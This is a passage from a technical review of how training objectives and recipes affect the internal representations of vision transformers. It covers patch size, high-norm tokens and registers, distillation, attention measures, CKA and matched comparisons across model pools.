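| 64 | 76.9% (8) | 78.1% (16) |
| 256 | 80.1% (4) | 81.0% (8) |
| 1,024 | 80.8% (2) | 82.3% (4) |
| 4,096 | 81.3% (1) | 82.9% (2) |

Smaller patches helped at both resolutions. With the token count held fixed, doubling the resolution added only 0.9 to 1.6 points, whereas going from 16 to 4,096 tokens added 13. Most of the gain seems to come from having more tokens, and some of it may come from the extra compute they require, since the runs matched the number of epochs rather than the number of operations. At 224 pixels, halving the patch width from 16 to 8 raised accuracy from 81.8% to 83.5%. This 1.7-point gain is nearly three times the 0.6-point ImageNet gap that Liu and colleagues measured between CLIP and DINO, so a mismatch in patch size could easily hide or reverse a difference of that size.

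Smaller patches don't always improve accuracy on other images. *Effect of Patch Size on Fine-Tuning Vision Transformers* (2026) fine-tuned models on medical scans. In one test, accuracy rose from 50.1% with patches 224 pixels wide to 77.8% with patches 4 pixels wide, then fell at widths of 2 and 1. On a three-dimensional dataset, intermediate patch sizes gave the worst results.

Patch size also affects where a model attends. *$A^2$* (2026) measured the share of the last layer's attention to patches that falls inside an object's hand-drawn bounding box. On ImageNet, the original DINO with a ViT-S scored 68% with 16-pixel patches and 72% with 8-pixel ones. A supervised ViT-S/16 trained on the same images scored 44%, so the training recipe made a much larger difference here than patch size did.

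A supervised experiment suggests the opposite. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) measured how often the patch most similar to the class token lay inside the object's box. When they enlarged the patches of a supervised ViT-Base from 16 to 28 pixels, the rate rose from 44% to 52%, while classification accuracy fell from 62% to 55%. The effect of patch size may depend on the objective, or the two measures may respond differently to patch size. Applying both measures to both kinds of model would settle this.

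### High-norm tokens and registers

In some vision transformers, a few patch tokens no longer represent their own patch. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) reports this in the largest DINOv2 model. Most of its patch tokens had a norm (vector length) below 100, but 2.37% exceeded 150. These high-norm tokens occurred mainly in plain background patches that resembled their neighbours.

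A linear probe predicted an ordinary token's position with 41.7% accuracy, but a high-norm token's position with only 22.8%. Another probe identified the type of aircraft in an image with 79.1% accuracy from a single high-norm token, compared with 17.1% from an ordinary one. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network reuses uninformative patches to store information about the whole image.

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* adds learned tokens called *registers*, which take part in attention but are discarded at the end. It compares DINOv2, OpenCLIP and the supervised method DeiT-III, each trained with and without four registers. The registers eliminated the high-norm patch tokens in all three, but their effect on object discovery (finding a box around an object without labels) varied. DINOv2 improved from 35.3 to 55.4 and DeiT-III from 11.7 to 27.1, while OpenCLIP slipped from 38.8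 to 37.1. Comparing a DINOv2 with registers to a CLIP without them therefore mixes a difference in architecture with the difference in objective.

Darcet and colleagues saw high-norm tokens in DINOv2 only at ViT-Large and above, and only after the first third of training. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) revised this account after testing more models. The table combines the two studies.

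| Family | Objective | Sizes without high-norm tokens | Sizes with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | Self-distillation | Small, Base | – |
| DINOv2 | Self-distillation with masked feature prediction | Small, Base | Large and above |
| OpenCLIP | Contrastive | – | Base and above |
| DeiT-III | Classification | – | Small and above |

Size alone can't explain this pattern, because OpenCLIP-Base had higher norms than OpenCLIP-Huge. Baxevanakis and colleagues also found that high norms and strange attention maps, which earlier work had treated as the same thing, don't always occur together. In DINOv2-Large, some patches drew a great deal of attention without having an unusual norm.

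The original DINO's lack of high-norm tokens may not be due to its objective, because neither study includes a DINO model larger than ViT-Base, and DINOv2 has no such tokens at that size either. A particular dataset is an unlikely cause of the tokens, since they appeared when Darcet and colleagues trained on ImageNet-22k and on licensed stock photographs. DeiT-III and DINOv2 both used ImageNet-22k in those runs, yet DeiT-III produced high-norm tokens at a smaller model size than DINOv2 is known to. The best explanation is that the training recipe changes the size at which they appear. It is unclear whether the loss itself is responsible, because the augmentation and schedule also differed.

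The mechanism is similar across objectives. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) traced the high norms in an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 to fewer than ten neurons in the MLP of one layer, and found similar neurons in DINOv2-Large. Redirecting those neurons' activity to an extra blank token gave a trained model a working register without retraining. Switching the neurons off instead cut OpenCLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet by about 20%, so the network depends on them. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) found only two or three high-norm tokens per image in CLIP and DINOv2, but removing them caused other tokens to take their place.

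Adding registers moves this computation to the registers but doesn't remove it. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) identified two reasons why a head might concentrate its attention on one token. Attention weights must sum to one, so a head that needs to contribute almost nothing can attend to a token whose value vector is almost zero. A head can also attend to a token with a normal value vector to add the same information to every position. Both patterns occurred in the largest DINOv2 model, and in the version with registers, the registers took over both.

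Registers also don't stop models from relying on the background. On Shi and colleagues' box test, a supervised transformer scored 42.7% without registers and 41.5% with them. The original DINO, which has no high norms to remove, scored 45.3% as a transformer and 71.1% as a convolutional network. This reliance therefore depends more on the architecture than on high norms. When Shi and colleagues restricted attention to small windows in every layer of a supervised ViT-Small, the score rose from 50.1% to 59.8%, but classification accuracy fell by 8.4 points.

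A more tightly controlled experiment suggests that the objective does affect a related problem, object discovery. *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* (November 2026) trained pairs of ViT-S/16 models on 100 ImageNet classes with the same data order, augmentation and schedule. One model in each pair used only DINO's image-level loss, and the other added a masked patch prediction loss, as DINOv2 does. In the pair trained from scratch, the patch loss raised nearest-neighbour accuracy from 66.3% to 69.7% but lowered object discovery by 5.6 points. DINOv2 has no high-norm tokens at this size, so the patch loss may explain part of the weakness at object discovery that Darcet and colleagues attributed to those tokens.

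Studies that define high-norm tokens by rank will find them in every model, even one without outliers. In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a few active features, on the top 2.37% of tokens in DINOv2-Small. They concluded that high-norm tokens carry texture and background, while registers carry more abstract content. But the earlier studies found no true high-norm tokens in DINOv2-Small, so the result probably describes ordinary tokens with relatively high norms.

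### Pooling and other structural choices

How a model pools its tokens can matter as much as its loss. When Shi and colleagues trained a ViT-B/16 on image-text pairs with attention pooling, it scored 55.8% on ImageNet and 10.7 on a segmentation test. With max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each dimension, it scored 53.1% and 71.9. Someone comparing two image-text models with different pooling could mistake the effect of pooling for an effect of language supervision.

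New objectives often come with architectural changes. JEM, the patch-level method from *Scalable Patch-Level Self-Supervised Learning*, has no class token and uses four registers. It therefore differs from the original DINOv2 in both its loss and its available tokens, and a measurement taken at DINOv2's class token has no equivalent in JEM.

Other details affect what a researcher can compare inside the network:

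- **Position encoding.** A linear probe can find learned position vectors in the residual stream, but rotary embeddings are never added to it. A probe for position therefore tests partly for the encoding scheme.
- **LayerScale.** This multiplies each block's output by learned factors, one per dimension, before adding it to the residual stream. Comparing the sizes of two blocks' contributions is misleading unless the factors are included.
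- **MLP type.** An ordinary MLP applies a nonlinearity to each hidden unit. A gated one multiplies two projections together, so a "neuron" is a different object in each.

### When small models copy a large one

Model distillation trains a small student network to reproduce the outputs of a larger, already trained teacher. In self-distillation, the teacher is a running average of the student. The two are easy to confuse in DINOv2, which *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (Mahaut and Baroni, 2026) describes as trained with "a mix of self supervision and model distillation". Meta used the largest DINOv2 and DINOv3 models as teachers for most of the smaller ones.

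Models of different sizes distilled from the same teacher are not independent runs. If the teacher acquired a quirk from its random seed or data, every student may inherit it, and four models with the same quirk amount to little more than one observation. Web-DINO is a better series for studying size because Fan and colleagues trained each model directly on images.

Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues (2025), in *The Platonic Universe*, measured how closely the representations of DINOv3's students match their teacher's. They ran ten families of models on images of about 1,670 galaxies from the ground-based Hyper Suprime-Cam (HSC) and the James Webb Space Telescope (JWST). For each galaxy, they found its ten nearest neighbours in each model's representation, then calculated the percentage of neighbours that two models shared, corrected for chance. "Others" in the table is the average agreement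 with models outside the DINOv3 family.

| DINOv3 model | Parameters | Teacher, HSC | Others, HSC | Teacher, JWST | Others, JWST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 21M | 25.0 | 24.3 | 27.8 | 23.0 |
| ViT-S+ | 29M | 25.7 | 23.2 | 27.8 | 21.5 |
| ViT-B | 86M | 26.0 | 23.1 | 31.3 | 22.4 |
| ViT-L | 300M | 29.4 | 18.7 | 37.4 | 18.0 |
| ViT-H+ | 840M | 29.3 | 15.0 | 40.5 | 16.0 |
| ViT-7B (teacher) | 6.7B | – | 17.6 | – | 19.4 |

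Larger students generally agreed more with the teacher and less with the other model families. The teacher agrees little with those families, so students that match it more closely should also agree less with them. This can't be the whole explanation, because ViT-H+ agrees with the other families even less than the teacher does. Borrell and colleagues caution that distillation coincides with other training differences in DINOv3, and that galaxy images are very different from the photographs on which these models mostly trained.

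A researcher who ignores distillation could read the falling columns as evidence that self-distillation makes larger models more idiosyncratic. The same problem affects the word-meaning results of Gjølbye and colleagues, where DINOv3-H matched the 7-billion-parameter model on countries and capitals. DINOv3-H learned from that larger model, so its score does not independently confirm that image-only training teaches such relations. The released DINOv2-Small and DINOv2-Base are also distilled models, and their lack of high-norm tokens may reflect how Meta trained them as much as their size.

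## Attention and representations in models trained on ImageNet with different objectives

In 2023, three studies compared the internals of vision transformers trained with different objectives. Their main results come from ViT-Base models with 16-pixel patches, most of them trained on ImageNet. None of the studies covers DINOv2 or DINOv3, so their results are dated. Later work still builds on their best-known claim that contrastive training produces long-range, uniform attention, while masked reconstruction produces local, varied attention.

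### The checkpoints and their remaining differences

*What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2023) mainly compared MoCo v3, which matches two altered copies of an image, with SimMIM, which reconstructs hidden patches. *Teaching Matters* (Walmer, Suri and colleagues) compared supervised classification, CLIP, DINO, MoCo v3, MAE and BEiT, which predicts a code for each hidden patch instead of its pixels. *Objectives Matter* (Shekhar, Bordes and colleagues, 2023) used MoCo v3, DINO and MAE.

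The studies mostly used released weights, so each model had been trained with its developers' own recipe. Li, Xie and colleagues (2021) had already encountered this problem in *Benchmarking Detection Transfer Learning with Vision Transformers*, where they fine-tuned such models to detect objects. They listed four "nuisance factors": the number of epochs, the position encoding, LayerScale and extra training data. The table covers epochs and data, and adds augmentation and the role of the class token.

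| Method | Training images | Epochs | Augmentation | Loss uses the class token? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 | ImageNet | 300 | Crops, flips, colour changes, blur | Yes |
| DINO | ImageNet | 300 or 400 | The same, plus small crops | Yes |
| MAE | ImageNet | 800 or 1,600 | Crops | No |
| SimMIM | ImageNet | 800 | Crops and flips | No |
| BEiT | ImageNet, plus about 250M images for the patch codes | 800 | Crops, flips, colour changes | No |
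| Supervised | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | – | Random distortions, mixed images | Yes |
| CLIP | 400M image-text pairs | 32 | Crops | Yes |

DINO and MAE each have two schedule lengths because Shekhar and colleagues list shorter schedules than other papers give for the released models. The shorter schedules may be those of the replicates they trained as a check. BEiT's training data is also uncertain. *Teaching Matters* describes its official BEiT as trained on ImageNet, but Li and colleagues trained their own because they found no ImageNet-only weights. The official model may therefore have been trained on a larger dataset.

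Li and colleagues measured the effect of two nuisance factors on detection. Doubling MAE's training from 800 to 1,600 epochs raised a ViT-L's score from 53.1 to 53.3, and replacing BEiT's unusual position encoding lowered its score from 53.3 to 53.1. MoCo v3 scored 49.3, so neither factor explains the masked models' lead. But they didn't test attention patterns or include augmentation among the nuisance factors. Of the ImageNet-only models in the table, all those with contrastive or self-distillation objectives also use strong augmentation and a trained class token, so comparing these checkpoints can't separate the effects of objective, augmentation and class token.

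### How far attention reaches and how much it varies

*Attention distance* is the average distance between a patch and the patches it attends to. If $A_{qk}$ is the weight that patch $q$ gives to patch $k$, and $p_q$ and $p_k$ are their positions, then for $N$ patches

$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_q\sum_k A_{qk}\,\lVert p_q - p_k\rVert$$

A head in which each patch attends only to itself has an attention distance of zero, and a head that attends evenly to the whole image has a distance of about half the image's width.

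*Normalised mutual information* measures how much a head's attention depends on which patch is asking:

$$\text{NMI} = \frac{I(q,k)}{\sqrt{H(q)\,H(k)}}$$

$I(q,k)$ is the reduction in uncertainty about the attended patch $k$ from knowing the querying patch $q$, and $H$ is entropy, the uncertainty in $q$ or $k$ alone. The score is 0 if every patch attends to the same places and 1 if each attends to a single patch that no other patch uses. It does not depend on the distance between the two patches. NMI is equally high whether every patch attends to its left-hand neighbour or to the patch diagonally opposite it in the image.

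Park and colleagues found that MoCo v3 had a much longer attention distance and much lower NMI than SimMIM in the later layers. Two distant patches in MoCo v3 had almost identical attention maps, both shaped like the main object. SimMIM's maps stayed near the querying patch and differed between patches. DINO behaved like MoCo v3, and MAE and BEiT behaved like SimMIM. The contrast between MoCo v3 and SimMIM also held for smaller transformers.

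These averages over heads can hide exceptions. In MoCo v3's third layer, a few heads had an NMI close to 1, so their attention depended almost completely on the querying patch. Anyone looking for circuits would want to examine those heads individually.

The third measure treats a layer's patch vectors as a grid and applies a Fourier transform, which separates slow changes across the image from rapid ones. Park and colleagues took the difference in log amplitude between the highest and lowest frequencies. MoCo v3 had weaker high frequencies than SimMIM, so its vectors varied more smoothly. It also lost less accuracy when the images contained fine-grained noise, and relied more on shape and less on texture when the researchers replaced the textures of objects.

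None of this shows that the loss caused the differences, since MoCo v3 and SimMIM had different recipes. A better test in the same study mixes the losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimMIM}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{MoCo}}$$

| Weight on the contrastive loss ($\lambda$) | iNaturalist accuracy (%) | ADE20K segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (SimMIM) | 62.1 | 35.4 |
| 0.2 | 68.8 | 42.2 |
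| 1 (MoCo v3) | 66.2 | 39.7 |

With $\lambda = 0.2$, attention depended on the querying patch in the early layers, as in SimMIM, and became uniform in the later layers, as in MoCo v3. The study lists one pretraining configuration, of 100 epochs, for the models that mix the two objectives. If the models with $\lambda = 0$ and $\lambda = 1$ also used it, comparing across $\lambda$ gives the study's best evidence about the effect of the objective, because only $\lambda$ differs.

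The study also shows that the decoder can make two models with similar reconstruction losses differ internally. SimMIM has a shallow prediction head, so its last layers have to do some of the reconstruction, whereas MAE has a separate decoder that users discard after training. SimMIM's last four layers suppressed high frequencies, while MAE's later encoder layers mostly kept them and had lower NMI than SimMIM's.

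Walmer and colleagues measured attention distance in six models. Every model had many long-range heads in its first layers and shorter distances around layers 3 to 6. After that, distance rose in the supervised, CLIP, DINO and MoCo v3 models but stayed lower in MAE and BEiT. *Teaching Matters* extends the comparison to 20 models, from ViT-Small to ViT-Huge, with patches 8 to 32 pixels wide. Model size and patch width hardly affected the order of local and global layers. This result rules out architecture as the main cause of the differences between methods, but each method also used its own data and augmentation.

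Masked modelling is local only in the later layers, and only in comparison with other methods. *Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders* (2026) reports that MAE attends over long distances from its first layers. The paper attributes this to MAE hiding most of an image's patches, which forces the encoder to attend to more distant ones. Masking may contribute, but it can't be the whole reason, because supervised and contrastive models that receive complete images also have long-range attention in their first layers.

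From about layer 7, heads in the supervised and CLIP models also repeatedly attended to the same few patches, which had no obvious connection with the image's content. These are probably the high-norm tokens that Darcet and colleagues later described. Walmer and colleagues connect the pattern with explicit supervision, but those two models also trained on far more images than DINO, MoCo v3 or MAE. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026) found a similar contrast in more recent checkpoints, with strong artefacts in the attention maps of DeiT III and CLIP but only a single stray patch in DINOv2's. DINOv2 also trained on a large dataset, so a large dataset alone doesn't produce strong artefacts.

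All 20 models, across every pretraining method, had heads that attend to a neighbouring patch in a fixed direction, such as the one directly above. Walmer and colleagues suggest that vision transformers need these heads to detect how features are arranged, since attention has no built-in sense of direction. A researcher who studied only DINO could easily have attributed these heads to self-distillation.

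### The class token can exaggerate differences

MAE's encoder includes a class token, but the token has no specific role in the reconstruction loss. *Beyond [cls]* (2024) found that this token attends mainly to itself and spreads the rest of its attention almost evenly over the patches. The entropy of that attention was close to 5.27, the maximum for 196 patches. In contrastive and self-distillation models, the class token's attention became more selective in deeper layers.

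This affects the downstream scores from Walmer and colleagues. They used the best layer of each frozen model, with the class token for classification and retrieval and patch tokens for the other two tasks. The keypoint column measures correspondence between objects.

| Method | ImageNet, nearest neighbours (%) | Landmark retrieval | Video segmentation | Matching keypoints (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
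| Supervised | 83.8 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 28.6 |
| CLIP | 75.8 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 30.7 |
| DINO | 76.1 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 28.3 |
| MoCo v3 | 71.6 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 25.9 |
| MAE | 45.2 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 22.7 |
| BEiT | 26.8 | 0.14 | 0.58 | 24.1 |

DINO beat MAE by 31 points on classification but by less than 6 on keypoints. Part of the 31-point gap probably comes from testing MAE on a token that its loss never trained. The supervised model's 83.8% is inflated because the model had already trained on the ImageNet labels.

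The best layer also depended on the method and the task. For keypoints it was layer 8 in CLIP and BEiT, 9 in DINO and 11 in MAE. Comparing all the models at layer 12 would therefore have penalised some more than others.

Shekhar and colleagues tested whether MAE has useful information in layers before the last. A linear probe on its final class token reached 67.7% accuracy on ImageNet, and combining the class tokens from all layers raised this to 70.1%. The same change lowered DINO's accuracy from 77.8% to 77.2%. MAE's information about categories is more spread out across layers than DINO's, but combining the layers closes only about a quarter of MAE's original gap to DINO.

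*Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations* (2026) classifies images by combining predictions from individual patches, with a weighting suited to each model family. For DINO, iBOT, DINOv2 and DINOv3, it weights patches by the class token's attention. For MAE and two other masked methods, it gives more weight to patches with confident predictions. This is fairer to MAE, but the models now differ in readout as well as objective.

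### Comparing whole representations

Two models' vectors can't be compared number by number, because their dimensions have no shared meaning. *Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) instead asks whether two layers treat the same images as similar. Let $\mathbf{X}$ and $\mathbf{Y}$ hold one layer's vectors from each model, with a row for each image. Then $\mathbf{K} = \mathbf{X}\mathbf{X}^\top$ and $\mathbf{L} = \mathbf{Y}\mathbf{Y}^\top$ contain the similarities between every pair of images, and

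$$\text{CKA}(\mathbf{K},\mathbf{L}) = \frac{\text{HSIC}(\mathbf{K},\mathbf{L})}{\sqrt{\text{HSIC}(\mathbf{K},\mathbf{K})\ \text{HSIC}(\mathbf{L},\mathbf{L})}}$$

HSIC, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, centres both matrices, multiplies their matching entries and adds up the products. CKA is close to 0 for unrelated layers and equals 1 if the two sets of vectors differ only by rotation and scale. The layers can have different widths, so CKA also works across architectures.

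Shekhar and colleagues found that MoCo v3 and DINO had very similar representations at matching depths, except in the last three blocks. MAE differed from both. Its first quarter resembled the first half of the other two models, and the rest resembled their second half. The attention and normalisation layers differed most, while the fully connected layers were more alike.

Walmer and colleagues used CKA to compare the same three methods but emphasised MAE's similarity to MoCo v3 and DINO in the final patch tokens. Both studies found MoCo v3 and DINO more similar to each other than to MAE, although the two accounts sound contradictory. That ordering is more reliable than a description of the methods as "similar" or "dissimilar", which depends on the layers and tokens compared.

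To compare the influence of objective and architecture, Shekhar and colleagues added convolutional networks. A transformer and a ResNet-50 that both learned by matching views were more alike than two transformers, one trained by matching views and the other by reconstruction. The evidence for reconstruction is weaker, because at similar depths a transformer and a convolutional network that both learned by reconstruction were only about as alike as two transformers with different objectives. The pair with the shared objective was clearly more alike only in comparisons between layers at very different depths.

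Models that shared an objective also shared a training recipe, including augmentation. Masked Siamese Networks (MSN) hides patches, as MAE does, but trains by matching views. Its representations resembled those of DINO and MoCo v3, so hiding patches isn't what makes MAE different. The difference could still come from the loss or the augmentation.

Shekhar and colleagues trained an image generator to reconstruct a picture from a model's representation. The generator produced objects facing either way when given DINO's or MoCo v3's representation, but with MAE's they always faced the same way as in the original. As with colour augmentation, the cause may be the random flips in the copies that DINO and MoCo v3 learned to match, rather than the losses alone.

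### What fine-tuning does to the differences

Fine-tuning on ImageNet labels makes the models more alike, mostly by changing the reconstruction models. Shekhar and colleagues found that a fine-tuned MAE closely resembled a MoCo v3 that had not been fine-tuned. The attention layers, which had differed most, became some of the most similar. MAE's final class token also came to hold the information that had been spread across layers, so adding earlier layers to the probe no longer helped.

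Park and colleagues also saw the gap shrink after fine-tuning, although they describe fine-tuned models as inheriting the properties of their pretraining. SimMIM's later layers became much less dependent on the querying patch, though its NMI generally remained above MoCo v3's. The difference in reliance on shape and texture also narrowed. *Beyond [cls]* reports a change in the same direction for the class token, whose attention to patches became more selective when MAE was fine-tuned.

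Comparing a fine-tuned MAE with a frozen DINO therefore tends to understate how differently the two were pretrained. Fine-tuning can also reverse a ranking, as the object-detection scores from Shekhar and colleagues show.

| Model | Frozen, all objects | Frozen, large objects | Fine-tuned, all objects | Fine-tuned, large objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 30.3 | 39.9 | 51.6 | 66.4 |
| MoCo v3 | 28.8 | 40.2 | 48.8 | 64.8 |
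| DINO | 32.6 | 44.1 | 47.7 | 62.5 |
| DINO without small crops | 30.0 | 40.8 | not tested | not tested |

DINO led with frozen weights and came last after fine-tuning. Shekhar and colleagues suspected that DINO's small crops explained its lead with frozen weights, so they trained a version without them, which scored 0.3 points below MAE. They conclude that reconstruction features transfer better to tasks that need precise locations. That difference is weak evidence for their conclusion, and in Walmer and colleagues' study, MAE came last on both patch-based tasks among the three methods the two studies share. The experiment shows more clearly that the small crops, an optional part of DINO's recipe, raised its score by 2.6 points, enough to change the ranking.

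### DINOv3 and hybrid losses

*Growing to See* (Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful recent test. It trained 24-layer ViT-L/16 models from scratch on ImageNet with the MAE and DINOv3 recipes. Its version of DINOv3 omitted registers and Gram anchoring but kept self-distillation and masked feature prediction, so its objective is a hybrid. The DINOv3 model's attention was most local around layer 11, then became broader and less dependent on the querying patch in later layers. This fits the earlier results for DINO and for the mixture of SimMIM and MoCo v3.

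Like the older studies, though, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the objective. MAE trained for about 160 epochs with simple crops and flips, while DINOv3 trained for about 200 with ten crops per image, colour changes and a different position encoding. Linear-probe accuracy was 60.3% for MAE and 83.4% for DINOv3. MAE's usual schedule is ten times longer than the one used here, so some of the difference may be due to MAE being undertrained.

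The paper's main experiment is better controlled and more troubling for claims about objectives. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues started some models with only four layers and repeatedly copied blocks of four until they reached full depth. Within each family, the loss, images, number of updates and final architecture stayed the same as in ordinary training, yet the attention patterns changed:

- **MAE** developed a repeating cycle of broad and local attention every four layers. One model reached full depth at about 36,000 updates and still had the cycle after 500,000.
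- **DINOv3** moved its most local attention from around layer 11 to layers 3 to 6.

The grown models were no worse than the originals. The MAE with copied final layers reached 63.6% on the linear probe with about 20% less compute, and the best grown DINOv3 reached 83.7% with 14% less. A difference in the depth at which attention turns local is therefore weak evidence of a difference between objectives, because the way a network reaches its full depth can also cause it. The broad attention at the end of DINOv3 is stronger evidence, since the grown and ordinary models became more similar towards the last layers.

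*From Local Cues to Global Percepts* (2025) also challenges the idea that masked reconstruction misses the overall structure of an image. It found that DINOv2 was significantly less sensitive to global structure than MAE and CLIP. The paper raises the possibility that combining masked prediction with an image-level loss harms this sensitivity, but the comparison can't show whether it does, because the MAE models were trained on ImageNet, DINOv2 on LVD-142M and the CLIP models on LAION-2B. DINOv2 also did better in its middle layers than in its last few, so the choice of layer accounts for some of its deficit. Running the same test on the SimMIM and MoCo v3 mixtures would be more informative, since those models share a training set and differ mainly in the weight on each loss.

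## Estimating the objective's effect from many existing models

The attention studies compared at most 20 checkpoints, too few to separate the objective's effect from those of data, scale and architecture. A pool of a hundred or more may include models that share an architecture or a training set but differ in objective. An analysis that uses those models can reach the opposite conclusion about the objective's effect from one that doesn't.

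Goldblum, Souri and colleagues (2023), in *Battle of the Backbones*, tested public checkpoints on classification, detection, segmentation and image retrieval. They converted every score to standard deviations above or below the average model and combined the results across tasks. The overall winners were a supervised ConvNeXt-Base, a supervised SwinV2-Base and a CLIP ViT-Base. Goldblum and colleagues attribute the supervised models' lead to larger training sets, so it may not reflect the training objective. Among models trained on datasets of similar size, the self-supervised ones did better.

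They acknowledge that a precise like-for-like comparison of public checkpoints is infeasible. Their ranking is for practitioners, who have to choose among existing models and don't need to know why one is better. It is also dated, since its self-supervised models predate DINOv2.

### Regression and matching

A regression uses the whole pool. Suppose model $i$ has outcome $Y_i$, trained on $D_i$ images and has $P_i$ parameters. Let $O_i$ be 1 for image-text models and 0 for supervised ones. The analyst fits

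$$Y_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 O_i + \beta_2 \log D_i + \beta_3 \log P_i + \varepsilon_i$$

and takes $\beta_1$ as the effect of the objective at a given size of dataset and model. This works only if the equation includes, in the right form, every difference that accompanies the objective and affects the outcome. The equation above omits augmentation, training length and the source of the images. It also assumes that the objective has the same effect at every size, unless the analyst adds interaction terms.

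Regression also needs each objective to occur with a range of datasets and sizes. The pool in Ciernik and colleagues (2024), *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, shows how badly this can fail. Among its 64 vision models, no image-text model trained on ImageNet or ImageNet-21k, every ImageNet-21k model was supervised, and only image-text models trained on the largest collections. The cost appears in the variance of the estimate:

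$$\text{Var}(\hat\beta_1) = \frac{\sigma^2}{(1-R^2)\sum_i (O_i - \bar{O})^2}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the errors $\varepsilon_i$, and $R^2$ is the share of the variation in objective that the other variables predict. If $R^2$ is 0.9, a hundred models give about as much information as ten models in which the objective is unrelated to the other variables. If $R^2$ is 1, the objective's effect cannot be estimated. When the two groups have no datasets in common, a regression on $\log D_i$ may still produce a number, but only by assuming that each group's trend continues into the other group's range.

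In matching, the analyst discards all models except those that share an architecture and training images but differ in objective, so the effect of dataset size does not need to be modeled. The remaining differences, such as augmentation and schedule, must either have no effect on the outcome or count as part of the recipe under study. The result applies only to the kinds of model that have a match, and the matched groups are often very small.

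### Measuring how much models share

*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) applied matching to a pool of 162 models: 99 convolutional networks, 51 transformers, 9 MLP-Mixers (which use neither convolution nor attention) and 3 hybrids. The outcome was how much of each model's representation recurs in the others.

They ran every model on 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object, and took the vectors $\mathbf{z}_i$ from the layer before the output. For each model they calculated the similarity of every pair of photographs,

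$$S_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert\mathbf{z}_i-\mathbf{z}_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. They then looked for a matrix $\mathbf{W}$ with 50 columns and no negative entries that comes closest to reproducing those similarities:

$$\min_{\mathbf{W}\ge 0}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \mathbf{S}-\mathbf{W}\mathbf{W}^{\top}\rVert_F^2$$

Each column is one *dimension* and gives every photograph a weight. One dimension might have high weights for food, another for round metallic objects. Dimensions from different models can be compared because they cover the same photographs, even when the models' original vectors have different widths.

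To compare two models, Mahner and colleagues paired their dimensions one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest total squared cosine similarity. The *universality* of dimension $k$ in model $m$ is its average match across the other models:

$$U_{m,k} = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m'\neq m}\cos^2\big(\mathbf{w}_{m,k},\ \mathbf{w}_{m',\pi(k)}\big)$$

$M$ is the number of models and $\pi(k)$ is the partner of dimension $k$. Two unrelated dimensions would overlap somewhat because neither has negative weights. Before averaging, the method therefore shuffles the photographs 1,000 times, sets the 95th percentile of the resulting matches to zero, and rescales the rest so that a perfect match is 1.

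The scores ran from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated factorisations of a single model agreed with a median of 0.84, so even the most widely shared dimensions were well short of a full match. People who looked at the photographs with the highest weights found no common theme in 78% of the least universal dimensions and 4% of the most universal ones. The universal dimensions mostly grouped photographs by kind of object.

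A model's universality, averaged over its 50 dimensions, had almost no correlation with its number of parameters (0.08) or its ImageNet accuracy (rank correlation −0.04).

### The matched comparisons

The table lists five comparisons within the pool. $\omega^2$ estimates the share of the variation between models that the factor accounts for, and $g$ is the difference between two group averages, measured in standard deviations. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the factor had no effect. Mahner and colleagues applied the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests.

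| What varies | Models | What stays the same | Estimated effect | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 64 | ImageNet classification | $\omega^2$ = 0.07 | .33 |
| Training task | 23 ResNet-50s | Architecture and images | $\omega^2$ = 0.60 | below .001 |
| Contrastive or other self-supervision | 10 ResNet-50s | Architecture and ImageNet | $g$ = 1.76 | .065 |
| SimCLR, CLIP or both | 9 vision transformers | YFCC15M images | $\omega^2$ = 0.38 | .43 |
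| ImageNet or ImageNet-21k | 12 | Architecture family | $g$ = −0.18 | above .99 |

Mahner and colleagues conclude that none of architecture, objective or training data accounts for universality on its own. For the objective, this is hard to reconcile with the middle three rows of the table, which all vary the objective and have large estimated effects, one of them clearly significant even after correction.

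The best-controlled comparison in Mahner and colleagues' study uses the Taskonomy models, ResNet-50s trained on the same images for different tasks. Networks trained to classify objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions, and those trained on two-dimensional tasks such as removing noise had the least. Mahner and colleagues give this result less weight because all the Taskonomy models scored low, with averages for groups of tasks between 0.05 and 0.12, against a median of 0.22 in the full pool. But the highest group average is still more than double the lowest. The comparison's main weakness here is that it covers only convolutional networks, and tasks that few general-purpose encoders are trained on.

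The comparison of self-supervised ResNet-50s isolates the objective less well. Its contrastive group includes SimCLR and MoCo, while the other group includes RotNet, which predicts how far an image has been rotated, and Jigsaw, which puts shuffled pieces in order. The methods also differ in their training recipes, so the loss may not be the cause of a difference between the groups.

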